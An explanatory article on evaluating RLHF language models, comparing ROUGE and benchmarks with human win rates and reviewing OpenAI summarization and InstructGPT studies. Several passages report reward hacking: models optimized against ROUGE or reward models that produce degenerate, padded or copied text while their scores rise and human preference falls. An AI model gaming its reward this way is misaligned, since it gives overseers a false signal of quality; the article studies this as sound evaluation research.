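# Human preference win rates and automatic metrics in the evaluation of RLHF models

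## What ROUGE, benchmarks and win rates measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people prefer. To show that the training worked, researchers can compute an automatic metric, a score that needs no human judge during testing, such as the number of words a summary shares with a human-written one. They can also show people two models' outputs for the same request, ask which is better, and report each model's win rate, the share of comparisons its output won.

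Between 2019 and 2022, the researchers who developed RLHF for language models made win rates the main result in their papers and kept automatic metrics as a secondary check. Two OpenAI papers were responsible for much of this change. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose text model, and produced InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions.

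### How RLHF works

Both papers use the same three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples that people have written. Stiennon and colleagues used the summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts, while Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers (people paid to write, compare or rate outputs) to write good answers to a set of prompts. In the second stage labelers compare outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler will choose. In the last stage a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the SFT model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. The researchers subtract a KL penalty from that score to keep the model close to its starting point. For each output the total reward is

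R = r − β · log(P / P₀)

where r is the reward model's score, P is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, P₀ is the probability that the original SFT model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An output that the new model produces readily and the old one would almost never have produced takes a large deduction. (The models that bear the name InstructGPT also kept training on ordinary pretraining text during this stage, a variant called PPO-ptx.)

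The reward model only predicts what people will prefer, and its predictions can be wrong. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized a model strongly enough for reward, the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with labelers' choices. A rising reward score is therefore poor evidence of success, and researchers need a measure that isn't used in training.

### Word overlap and benchmark scores

For summaries, the usual outside measure was ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, the human-written text that a dataset treats as correct. Suppose the reference is "He left her after the argument". The summary "She left him after the argument" reverses who left whom, yet it shares four of the six reference words. The summary "They broke up following a fight" omits who left whom but contains nothing false, and it shares no words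 with the reference.

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also score the false summary above the paraphrase, which gets zero on both. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and the false summary matches two of the five pairs in the reference ("after the" and "the argument"). ROUGE-L, the version used in the InstructGPT evaluation, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For the false summary, that sequence is "left … after the argument", which is again four words out of six.

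Six-word summaries exaggerate the problem. Longer summaries of the same text nearly always share some names and nouns, and researchers average ROUGE over thousands of documents, so a system that misses the subject of most articles will usually score lower than one that finds it. But swapped roles are a real kind of error. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on reference summaries with the participants' roles reversed, and the larger model scored the original above the altered version 97.2% of the time. Such an edit changes an overlap count very little. The same paper found that ROUGE's agreement with labelers could fall to about chance.

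A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers and its own scoring rule. Accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the correct answer and the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's. BLEU, a score for translation, measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, and lowers the score of translations that are too short.

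F1 penalizes extra words even when the answer is right. Ouyang and colleagues show an item from DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, that asks which age group in a city had the second most people. The target is "25 to 44". If a model replies "25 to 44 years old", its answer contains the whole target, but only three of its five words match, so its F1 by plain word overlap is 0.75.

The scoring procedure further limits what a benchmark measures. On multiple-choice items, Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so the model wrote nothing. When the model did write an answer, they cut it off at the first line break, which is reasonable for a short factual answer but strange for a letter or a story. In one of the study's datasets from OpenAI's customers, labelers classed about 57% of prompts as open-ended generation or brainstorming and only about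 18% as classification or question answering, the tasks that automatic metrics handle best.

Benchmarks are still useful. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect scoring against an answer key, and anyone can rerun the test next year and compare the results directly. For a question with one correct answer, a key is better evidence than the opinion of someone who may not know the answer. However, most of what people asked these models to write has no answer key to score it against.

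### From judgments to a win rate

A win rate needs no reference text. Judges see two outputs for the same prompt and pick one, or declare a tie, and the researcher computes

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Suppose a model wins 520 comparisons against an opponent, ties 130 and loses 350. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is (520 + 65) / 1,000, or 58.5%. Some researchers drop ties instead, which gives 520 / 870, or 59.8%. The gap is small because there are few ties. With 300 wins, 600 ties and 100 losses, the first rule gives 60% and the second gives 75%. Two equally good models should each have a win rate near 50% under either rule.

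*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to estimate how far a result such as 58.5% could be from the figure that a much larger test would give. It treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. Each comparison scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. In the example, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.46. Dividing this by the square root of the number of comparisons, 1,000, gives a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.8 points, from roughly 55.7% to 61.3%. Calculating the standard error with the usual shortcut for yes-or-no scores, √(p(1 − p)/n), would give plus or minus 3.1 points. Miller notes that this shortcut tends to produce intervals that are too wide when scores can be fractional. Halving the interval requires four times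 as many comparisons.

Papers don't all use the same convention for error bars. Ouyang and colleagues report 95% intervals in the InstructGPT paper, while Stiennon and colleagues report one standard error in the summarization paper, so "± 3" in the first expresses about the same uncertainty as "± 1.5" in the second.

The calculation assumes that the 1,000 judgments are independent, and often they are not. Suppose they came from 200 prompts, with five labelers judging the same pair of outputs for each. If one output contains an obvious blunder, all five will probably vote against it, and the last four votes add little information. If the five labelers always agree, the researcher has only 200 independent observations, and the interval widens from 2.8 points to 6.4. If the correlation between votes on the same prompt is 0.5, the interval is about 4.9 points. At that width, 58.5% is still distinguishable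 from 50%, but a lead of four points would not be distinguishable from a tie.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller borrows from the social sciences, cover the range between these cases by adding up how strongly the scores within each group vary together. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, where many questions share one passage. It was 1.88 times the naive one on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 times on another reading test. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for these calculations, applies the same warning to repeated sampling of a single item. Similarly, if three labelers supply most of the votes, their shared habits do not average out.

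RLHF studies produce groups of correlated comparisons by design. Ouyang and colleagues collected training comparisons by asking labelers to rank between four and nine outputs at once, because this is faster than showing pairs. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, but they all come from one person judging responses to one prompt. The researchers called these comparisons "very correlated" and found that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when they shuffled the pairs into the training data as separate examples.

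Researchers often measure several models against the same opponent on the same prompts, which can also help them tell whether one model's win rate is really higher than another's. If two win rates each have an interval of 2.8 points, their difference has an interval of about 4 points when the researcher treats them as unrelated. Miller recommends computing the difference prompt by prompt instead. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, because both tend to win on the same prompts, the interval on the difference shrinks to 2.8 points without any additional data.

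### One score for each model

Pairwise win rates become unwieldy as models multiply: ten models make 45 pairings. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, reduces them to one score per model. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Only the difference between the scores matters, and it equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. A win rate of 58.5% corresponds to a difference of 0.34, or about 60 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which uses the same formula in different units. The scores can also be used to predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 58.5% of the time and B beats C 58.5% of the time, the differences add, so A should beat C about 66.5% of the time.

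RLHF training uses the same equation, but with scores for individual outputs. The difference between two outputs' rewards is the log odds that a labeler will prefer one to the other, and researchers train the reward model to make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The method assumes that each model has a single strength that applies against every opponent, and this assumption can fail badly. Suppose a test has equal numbers of coding questions, poems and emails. Three models rank A, B, C on code, B, C, A on poems, and C, A, B on emails, and the higher-ranked model always wins. Over the whole test, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so the method gives all three models the same score and wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert objects more generally that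 human preferences have many dimensions and can be cyclic, while the method reduces them to one number. How much this matters depends on the models. A single score may lose very little for systems that differ mainly in overall competence.

### What a win rate depends on

The meaning of a win rate depends on the researchers' choice of prompts, baseline (the fixed opponent), judges, instructions to the judges and treatment of ties. The two OpenAI studies differ on nearly all of these choices.

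| Choice | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reddit posts to summarize | Requests from OpenAI customers whose data played no part in training |
| Baseline | The human-written reference summaries | The SFT model with 175 billion parameters |
| Judges | Hired labelers, trained to agree with the researchers | About 40 screened contractors, plus a separate group who had supplied no training data |
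| Instructions | Prefer the summary that best conveys the post to someone who cannot read it | For most tasks, put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness |
| Format and ties | A 9-point scale of confidence that one summary is better | A ranking of all outputs, with ties encouraged for similar quality |

The baseline has the most visible effect on a win rate. In the first study, a win rate above 50% means that labelers preferred the model's summaries to those of the people who wrote the posts. In the second, it means that they preferred the model's outputs to those of another model, which the researchers chose because its performance was near the middle of the models they wanted to compare. That choice is sensible because a very weak baseline would push every win rate towards 100% and make good models hard to tell apart. But because the baselines differ, a 60% win rate in one study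 is not comparable to 60% in the other. Win rates also change with the baseline within a single study. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of comparisons with plain GPT-3, but 71% when worked examples were added before GPT-3's prompts.

The choice of prompts can also favour one model. Customers had written the prompts in the main test for earlier InstructGPT models, in a style that probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

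Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing outputs for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The published win rates therefore measure success by a somewhat different standard from the one the reward model had learned. This arguably makes the test harder and the result more impressive, but readers can't tell that the standard changed from the percentage alone. The judges also had to infer what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted, and they disagreed with each other in roughly a quarter of cases.

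### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate ignores the size of each win. A model that is very slightly better than its opponent on every prompt will win 100% of comparisons if the judges notice the difference. A model that is far better on 60% of prompts and slightly worse on the rest will win only 60%, though most users would be happier with it. Labelers in the summarization study recorded how confident they were in each choice on a 9-point scale, but the win rate leaves that information out.

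An output can win a comparison without being good. If both answers to a factual question are invented, a judge can still prefer the better-written one, and that comparison counts toward the win rate like any other.

Ratings fill part of this gap. With a Likert score, as researchers in this field use the term, a labeler rates a single output on a fixed scale, usually from 1 to 7, so two bad outputs can both receive a 2. Stiennon and colleagues collected ratings for overall quality, coverage, accuracy and coherence. They relied on them particularly for news articles, where their model's summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news, which made direct comparisons hard to interpret. However, ratings require labelers to share a standard. One person may give a 5 where another gives a 6, and the same person may grow stricter over an afternoon. Choosing between two texts does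 not require this calibration. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons for training, citing earlier research that supported doing so. Lambert reports that almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as a supplement. He also points out that researchers must choose the form of the comparison, since a five-point scale with a neutral middle lets labelers call two outputs equal, while the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude made them favor one every time.

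Ouyang and colleagues used both formats. Labelers first gave each output a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it had failed to follow the instruction, and then ranked the same outputs against each other. The yes-or-no answers show how often a model still fails even when its outputs are preferred, which a ranking cannot show. On tasks where the output should have used only the text provided, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

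## Testing ROUGE against human choices

Researchers have tested ROUGE against human preferences in two ways. Some took a fixed set of summaries and checked whether people preferred the ones with higher ROUGE scores. Others built systems to produce summaries with high ROUGE scores, then asked people to judge the results. The second test is stricter, because a metric that matches human preferences fairly well on ordinary summaries may stop doing so on summaries produced to maximize it.

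### Whole systems and single summaries

The case for ROUGE rested on older studies, which had found that ROUGE scores averaged over many documents rank summarization systems in much the same order as people do. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) accept that finding in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, but point out that ROUGE is far worse at distinguishing good summaries of a single document from mediocre ones.

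In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) paid crowd workers to judge four systems' answers to questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of questions paired with text passages. ROUGE-L and the workers' judgments correlated well when averaged by system, though four systems provide only weak evidence. Among the individual answers of one system, the correlation was only 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

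In their counts, ROUGE erred mostly by giving correct answers low scores. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 304 had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, and workers judged 94% of those correct. But they also judged 71% of the 1,151 low-scoring answers correct, close to the 76% for all answers. Low scores were therefore almost useless for identifying wrong answers, although a high score was good evidence that an answer was right. One correct definition of onomatopoeia scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference.

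A team can therefore improve its system's answers without changing its ROUGE score, or raise the score without improving the answers. Chaganty and colleagues cite a 2008 paper on DUC, a summarization competition where entrants had tuned their systems until their ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, though human ratings of the same systems had hardly improved.

Could such a weak signal at least make human evaluation cheaper? Suppose people judge 200 randomly chosen outputs, and those 200 happen to have above-average ROUGE scores. They are probably a slightly lucky draw, so the researcher can lower the estimate of the system's quality a little. Chaganty and colleagues worked out how many fewer judgments this correction requires. The number falls by a factor of

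(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and average human judgment, and γ compares two variances: how much judges differ over the same output, divided by how much outputs differ in quality. In their data γ was about 1 both for the correctness of answers and for the overall quality of summaries. With ρ at 0.31, the formula gives a factor of 1.05, a saving of about 5%. Even a perfect metric would only halve the work, because the judges' own noise remains. In their experiments the saving was between 7% and 13%, and they proved that no other unbiased method can guarantee a larger one from the same metric.

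Results on news were worse. For *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019), five people rated each summary that 13 systems had written for 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset that uses the bullet-point highlights published with news stories as its references. Across all 13 systems, no version of ROUGE correlated above 0.08 with ratings of relevance, factual consistency, fluency or coherence. Correlations between rankings were higher, at roughly 0.25 to 0.31. The systems were hard to tell apart, since their average ROUGE-1 scores (which count single words) all lay between 39.5 and 41.6 out of 100.

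Kryściński and colleagues tried five and ten references per article, which gives a paraphrase more chances to match, but ROUGE's correlations with human ratings mostly got weaker. Another of their experiments suggests why the choice of reference is so arbitrary. They asked five people to summarize an article and mark the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, and at least three of the five people agreed on only 0.63 sentences per article. All five agreed on about one sentence in every 36 articles. Agreement roughly doubled when the researchers supplied three questions that the summary had to answer. Without such guidance, a good summary may overlap little with the reference because its author thought other facts mattered more.

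Kryściński and colleagues also read 200 summaries by systems that write their own sentences, and found factual inconsistencies in 30% of them. These included swapped roles, which barely change the overlap score. One summary described a teacher who had tackled a gunman at his school as the person who opened fire.

Böhm and colleagues used a larger set of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, with ratings that Chaganty's team had collected. ROUGE's correlations with overall quality were about 0.3 in this set. The set included the human-written references, which may partly explain the difference from the 0.08 in the other study. Böhm and colleagues also tested how well each metric could identify good summaries, which they defined as those that had a high average rating and ranked in the top two of the five for their article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-L marked as good met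 this definition.

Correlations are easier to compare with win rates after conversion into agreement on pairs. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the metric and the people will order a random pair the same way with probability

½ + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to about 60% agreement with human choices, and 0.08 to 52.5%, barely above chance. The best metric that Böhm and colleagues trained on the human ratings reached 0.53, or about 68%, without using a reference. The test favored it somewhat, because the training and test ratings came from the same workers, judging the same systems on the same kind of article.

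Most of these ratings came from crowd workers, who may be poor judges. Fabbri and Kryściński (2020) responded in *SummEval* by collecting both expert and crowd ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries and re-evaluating 14 automatic metrics against them.

### Agreement on pairs of summaries

Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE in the form closest to a win rate, by measuring how often labelers chose the summary with the higher ROUGE score from two summaries of the same text. The same model produced both summaries in a pair, with some randomness so that they differed. A metric therefore couldn't do well just by favoring the better model's output.

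They ran the same test on some much simpler rules, such as choosing the longer summary or the one that copies more from the source. Another rule was to choose the summary that the supervised model gave the higher probability. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each rule matched a labeler, plus or minus one standard error. The first three columns cover Reddit posts, and "B" stands for billions of parameters.

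| Rule | 1.3B supervised | 6.7B supervised | 6.7B human feedback | 6.7B supervised, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 70.8 ± 2.6 | 60.4 ± 5.9 | 66.9 ± 4.3 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 1.1 | 62.3 ± 2.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| ROUGE | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 55.2 ± 1.4 |
| Copying | 58.0 ± 1.2 | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 52.7 ± 2.1 | 49.6 ± 1.4 |
| Length | 54.4 ± 1.3 | 56.9 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 2.2 | 62.4 ± 1.4 |
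| Probability (6.7B model) | 61.9 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 1.2 | 47.3 ± 2.2 | 47.6 ± 1.4 |

On pairs from the smallest supervised model, ROUGE matched labelers 57.7% of the time, close to what the correlations of Böhm and colleagues would predict. People disagree about many of these pairs, so the fair comparison is with a second labeler, who achieved 68.6%. ROUGE therefore beat chance by 7.7 points, compared with 18.6 for a person. A measure of copying did just as well as ROUGE and doesn't require a human-written reference. On news, choosing the longer summary beat ROUGE by seven points.

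The reward model did about as well as another labeler in every column. It learned from many labelers' choices, so it may partly average out the quirks that make each one unpredictable.

ROUGE did worst on pairs from the model trained with human feedback, where its agreement with labelers fell to 49.9%. Stiennon and colleagues conclude that ROUGE fails to track quality as models improve. That may be right, but these pairs were probably also harder to judge, since two samples from a model that writes consistently decent summaries will often be about equally good. Agreement between labelers fell to 60.4%, and the reward model lost 8.5 points relative to the first column, slightly more than ROUGE did.

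A rough calculation shows how much of the fall could come from noisier human choices. It assumes that each pair contains one better summary and that every labeler independently has the same chance of picking it. Two labelers will then agree 68.6% of the time if that chance is about 80%, and 60.4% if it is about 73%. If ROUGE identified the better summary as often as before, the added noise would lower its agreement with labelers from 57.7% to about 56%. The actual figure was six points below that. The calculation probably understates the effect of the harder pairs, because a metric will also be less accurate when two summaries are close in quality. The 60.4% is also uncertain, since its standard error implies a sample of only about 70 pairs and its 95% interval runs from 49% to 72%.

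Another reason to expect ROUGE to do badly on a better model is that, by this stage, labelers preferred the model's summaries to the references for most posts. Overlap with the reference is a sensible target while the model writes worse than the reference's author, but once it writes better, moving closer to the reference can make its summaries worse.

ROUGE's agreement with a majority vote of at least three labelers varied widely. It matched the majority on 75.0% of the news pairs, far above its 55.2% against single labelers, but on only 35.0% of the human-feedback pairs. The standard errors were 6.7 and 10.5 points, which implies about 40 news pairs and 20 human-feedback pairs, so neither result is strong evidence. The news result still leaves open the possibility that noisy labels make ROUGE look less accurate than it is.

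### Selecting summaries for their ROUGE scores

By 2017, researchers were using ROUGE as a training reward. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three ways of training a news summarizer: imitating reference summaries, reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a mixture of the two. For 100 articles, five crowd workers then scored each summary from 1 to 10 on readability and on how well it covered the important parts of the article.

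| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE score and by far the least readable text. One summary of a Formula 1 report scored 50 on ROUGE-1, well above the other two models' summaries, although it broke down into one-word sentences such as "In." and "And." ROUGE-1 counts words that also occur in the reference, whether or not they form a sentence. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

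The best evidence for ROUGE in this experiment is that the mixture beat pure imitation on both human ratings, so the ROUGE reward contained useful information. But it had to be combined with imitation to keep the language fluent, much as RLHF uses a KL penalty.

Böhm and colleagues made a more direct comparison by taking an existing summarizer that used ROUGE as its reward and replacing that reward with a metric they had trained on human ratings. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles, and the version with the learned reward got the higher rating on 75% of them, against 15% for the original. The sample was small, but the two versions differed only in the reward for choosing sentences and a cap on length, and the difference in average ratings was statistically significant.

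In a companion experiment, five people rated three systems that summarize by extracting whole sentences, including one that Böhm and colleagues had trained with their learned reward. The people ranked the systems in the reverse of their ROUGE order. The system with the highest ROUGE scores also produced the longest summaries, averaging 94.5 tokens (words or parts of words) against 83.4 and 85.6 for the others, and it sometimes included the same sentence twice. Böhm and colleagues think the length of its summaries explains its high ROUGE scores, citing research in which longer summaries scored higher within this range. The result also weakens the idea that ROUGE can reliably rank systems if scores are averaged over many documents. Averaging removes random errors, but if a metric gives higher scores to longer summaries, a system that always writes longer ones will keep that advantage however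 many documents are added.

Stiennon and colleagues used a simpler method that involves no training at all. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N summaries of the same post, a metric scores them, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N puts more pressure on the metric. Only the order of the scores matters, so the method allows a comparison between ROUGE and a reward model even though they use different scales. The researchers can also calculate how far selection moves the output away from what the model would ordinarily write. The KL divergence, the average of the log ratio in the KL penalty, is

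log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048, the largest value they tried.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" sampled N summaries of each post from the 1.3B supervised model, selected the best one according to ROUGE or one of three reward models, and asked labelers to compare it with the reference summary. The win rate of summaries selected by ROUGE peaked at a smaller N and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and it fell much faster after the peak. ROUGE did worse even though it is computed from the human-written reference, while the reward models judged summaries using only the post.

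A weak correlation is enough to explain the lower peak. If quality and metric scores both follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 2,048 summaries will be about 3.4 standard deviations above average on the metric. Its quality will be about 1.0 standard deviation above average if the correlation is 0.3, and about 1.8 if it is 0.53. In this idealized case, though, quality never falls as N grows. Quality can fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes at the extremes, so that the highest scores go to odd texts that the metric overrates. Such texts rarely turn up when there are only a few samples to choose from.

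### Pushing a reward model too far

The anti-correlation mentioned earlier between reward and labelers' choices shows that reward models fail in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues found this by using PPO to train a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and having labelers compare each model's summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, the win rates predicted by the reward model kept rising while the actual win rates fell.

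The researchers published samples from one of the over-optimized models, which had reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. They describe the summaries as long, poor in quality and "full of idiosyncrasies", though still reflecting the rough gist of the post. The best-of-2,048 test reached a divergence of only 6.6, but the two figures are not equivalent measures of optimization pressure, because PPO moved further from the original model than best-of-N did to reach the same reward.

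Tests of the final reward models revealed some weaknesses that training could exploit. In one test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, and the larger model did so about a quarter of the time. But in another test, the larger model scored a post's title written twice above the title written once in about 42% of cases. A summarizer trained hard against either model could plausibly learn to pad its summaries in these ways.

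### When the references are poor

References can be wrong. When Chaganty and colleagues had workers check the references in MS MARCO, the workers judged only 73.5% of them correct. In one case, two systems copied a wrong reference about when a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move, and both received a perfect ROUGE-L score of 1.0.

CNN/DailyMail has a similar problem. Kryściński and colleagues found obvious flaws, such as links to other articles or leftover web code, in about 4% of its test-set references. Stiennon and colleagues found a more general weakness. Their labelers gave the references an average of 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 7, lower than the 6.23 they gave a crude alternative, the first three sentences of each article.

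Length accounts for most of the gap. The opening sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314, and labelers tended to reward the extra coverage. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each additional 100 characters raised the rating of the opening sentences by 0.34 points. Shortening them by 161 characters to match the references would therefore lower their rating by about 0.55 points to 5.68, still slightly above that of the references.

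The researchers suspected a labeling error, so they checked a sample of 143 comparisons. In 20 of them, the labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference, and their explanations made sense. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article. News sites write their highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten contained information that appeared nowhere in the article, which looks made up to a labeler. Some references had both faults. The reference won by a similar margin in seven other comparisons.

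The opening sentences of a news article make a strong summary because journalists tend to put the most important information first. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to mark the most important sentences in news articles, nearly 60% of the selections fell in the first third of the text. ROUGE scores reveal little about how good this simple method is. The opening three sentences had a ROUGE-1 score of 40.2, higher than only five of the 13 systems in that study. A system that reproduced every reference word for word would score 100, but the labelers in the OpenAI study would presumably give it 5.54, the same score they gave the references.

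Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts for training partly because of these results. On Reddit, ROUGE ranked the models in the wrong order. When each model wrote its most probable summary, the human-feedback models scored slightly below the supervised ones, although labelers clearly preferred the human-feedback models.

On news, however, ROUGE matched the labelers' ratings on which Reddit-trained models transferred better. The 6.7B human-feedback model had a higher ROUGE score than the supervised model of the same size, and labelers rated it 5.25 against 4.41. A 6.7B model trained on the news references themselves had a much higher ROUGE score than the human-feedback model, but its rating of 5.4 was only slightly higher. Its summaries averaged 300 characters, close to the references' 314, while the human-feedback model's averaged 175. A 175-character summary can contain little more than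 half the words of a typical reference, so its ROUGE score would suffer even if every word were well chosen.

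## Head-to-head comparisons in summarization, 2019 to 2020

OpenAI researchers first trained summarizers on human comparisons in 2019 and got very high win rates, which they treated with caution. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. In 2020, an overlapping team largely kept the training method but overhauled how it collected human judgments.

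### Models that learned to copy

In the 2019 study, labelers saw four summaries of the same text and picked the best. Showing four instead of two let them judge more summaries for each text they read. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the summarizer against it. The main summarizers used 60,000 choices, but simpler tasks needed far fewer. For continuing passages of fiction in a given style, 5,000 choices were enough to train a version of GPT-2 that labelers preferred to the original model 88% of the time when the style was happy and 86% when it was vividly descriptive.

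For summarization, the researchers collected labels "online", while training was still running. A reward model trained only on summaries by the original GPT-2 may misjudge summaries by a model that has since changed, so they kept sending new summaries to freelancers at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and retrained the reward model 19 times. According to OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, which made quality control difficult. Scale tested its freelancers by mixing in questions on which several trusted labelers had already agreed. But these test questions used summaries by the original GPT-2, so as the trained model's style changed, a freelancer could in principle tell the tests from the real work.

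For the final evaluation, three labelers compared two summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided the winner. The table shows how often the first option in each row won. "Feedback model" is the model trained on 60,000 choices without first imitating reference summaries.

| Comparison | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback model against supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Feedback model against supervised model with feedback training added | 80% | 74% |
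| Feedback model against reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Feedback model against the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences against reference summaries | 97% | 89% |

Majority voting makes these percentages more lopsided than single votes would. If each labeler independently had an 88% chance of choosing the feedback model's summary, a majority of three would choose it 96% of the time. An 88% win rate against human-written summaries would still be very high.

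The last two rows show that labelers preferred the first three sentences of a text to the trained model's summaries, and overwhelmingly preferred them to the references, even though copying those sentences requires no training. The trained model had also moved towards copying. Ziegler and colleagues describe it as a "smart copier" that copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. It did choose what to copy. On Reddit, 28.3% of its summaries opened with the same three words as the post, but only 0.2% did so when the post began with a filler word such as "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 also skipped these openings before this training, so it may have learned nothing from the reward model except to copy.

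The copying model made unsupported claims less often than the models that paraphrased more. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and counted those that made only claims supported by the text. The copying model passed on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, the supervised model on 8 and 19, and the model with both kinds of training on 11 and 20. The latter two did worse because they often swapped names or merged unrelated sentences when paraphrasing. The instructions told labelers to penalize information that did not appear in the text and did not mention copying, so labelers who favored copied sentences may have been following the instructions. Their disagreement with ROUGE is also harder to judge, because the model with both kinds of training had the highest ROUGE scores of the trained models on both datasets, though 19 of its 30 Reddit summaries contained unsupported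 claims.

However, accuracy can't explain why labelers preferred copies to the references, because the researchers found the references accurate and thought they conveyed the overall message better than the copies did. The researchers suspected that labelers were in a hurry. Seeing whether a summary repeats the source is much faster than checking a paraphrase, so a labeler can work quickly by following what OpenAI described as the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

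That explanation is plausible, but the published samples suggest that labelers sometimes had good reason to reject a reference. One Reddit user had summarized a long, emotional post about a favorite musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Almost any three sentences from the post would tell a reader more. Length probably mattered too, because the researchers cut the models' summaries off at a line break between 55 and 75 tokens, while a reference could be as short as that seven-word summary. The experiment was not set up to separate the effects of all these influences on the win rates.

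Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who had trained it, because a high win rate then shows that the model has learned what those labelers choose, which may not be what the researchers wanted. They routinely judged samples themselves because they trusted their own effort, but they were uneasy about publishing those judgments and did so only for the accuracy check. They concluded that poor data had limited the results and that collecting labels in batches would make such problems easier to catch.

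### The 2020 redesign

Stiennon and colleagues first changed the texts, training only on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which is named after the abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") that users put before their own summaries. They kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. The narrow range limits how much length can affect a comparison with a reference summary, and the lower bound removes very short joke summaries.

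The researchers also collected comparisons in batches instead of online. For each batch, they sent labelers a large set of comparisons, trained a reward model on everything collected so far, and kept that model fixed while training a summarizer against it. Later batches included summaries from the new models. Working in batches gave them time to inspect the labels before using them, and a bug in one stage no longer stopped the others. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) counted 47 distinct pairings of summary sources in the released training comparisons and 241 in the validation set. The reward models were therefore evaluated on summaries from a wider range of sources than they were trained on.

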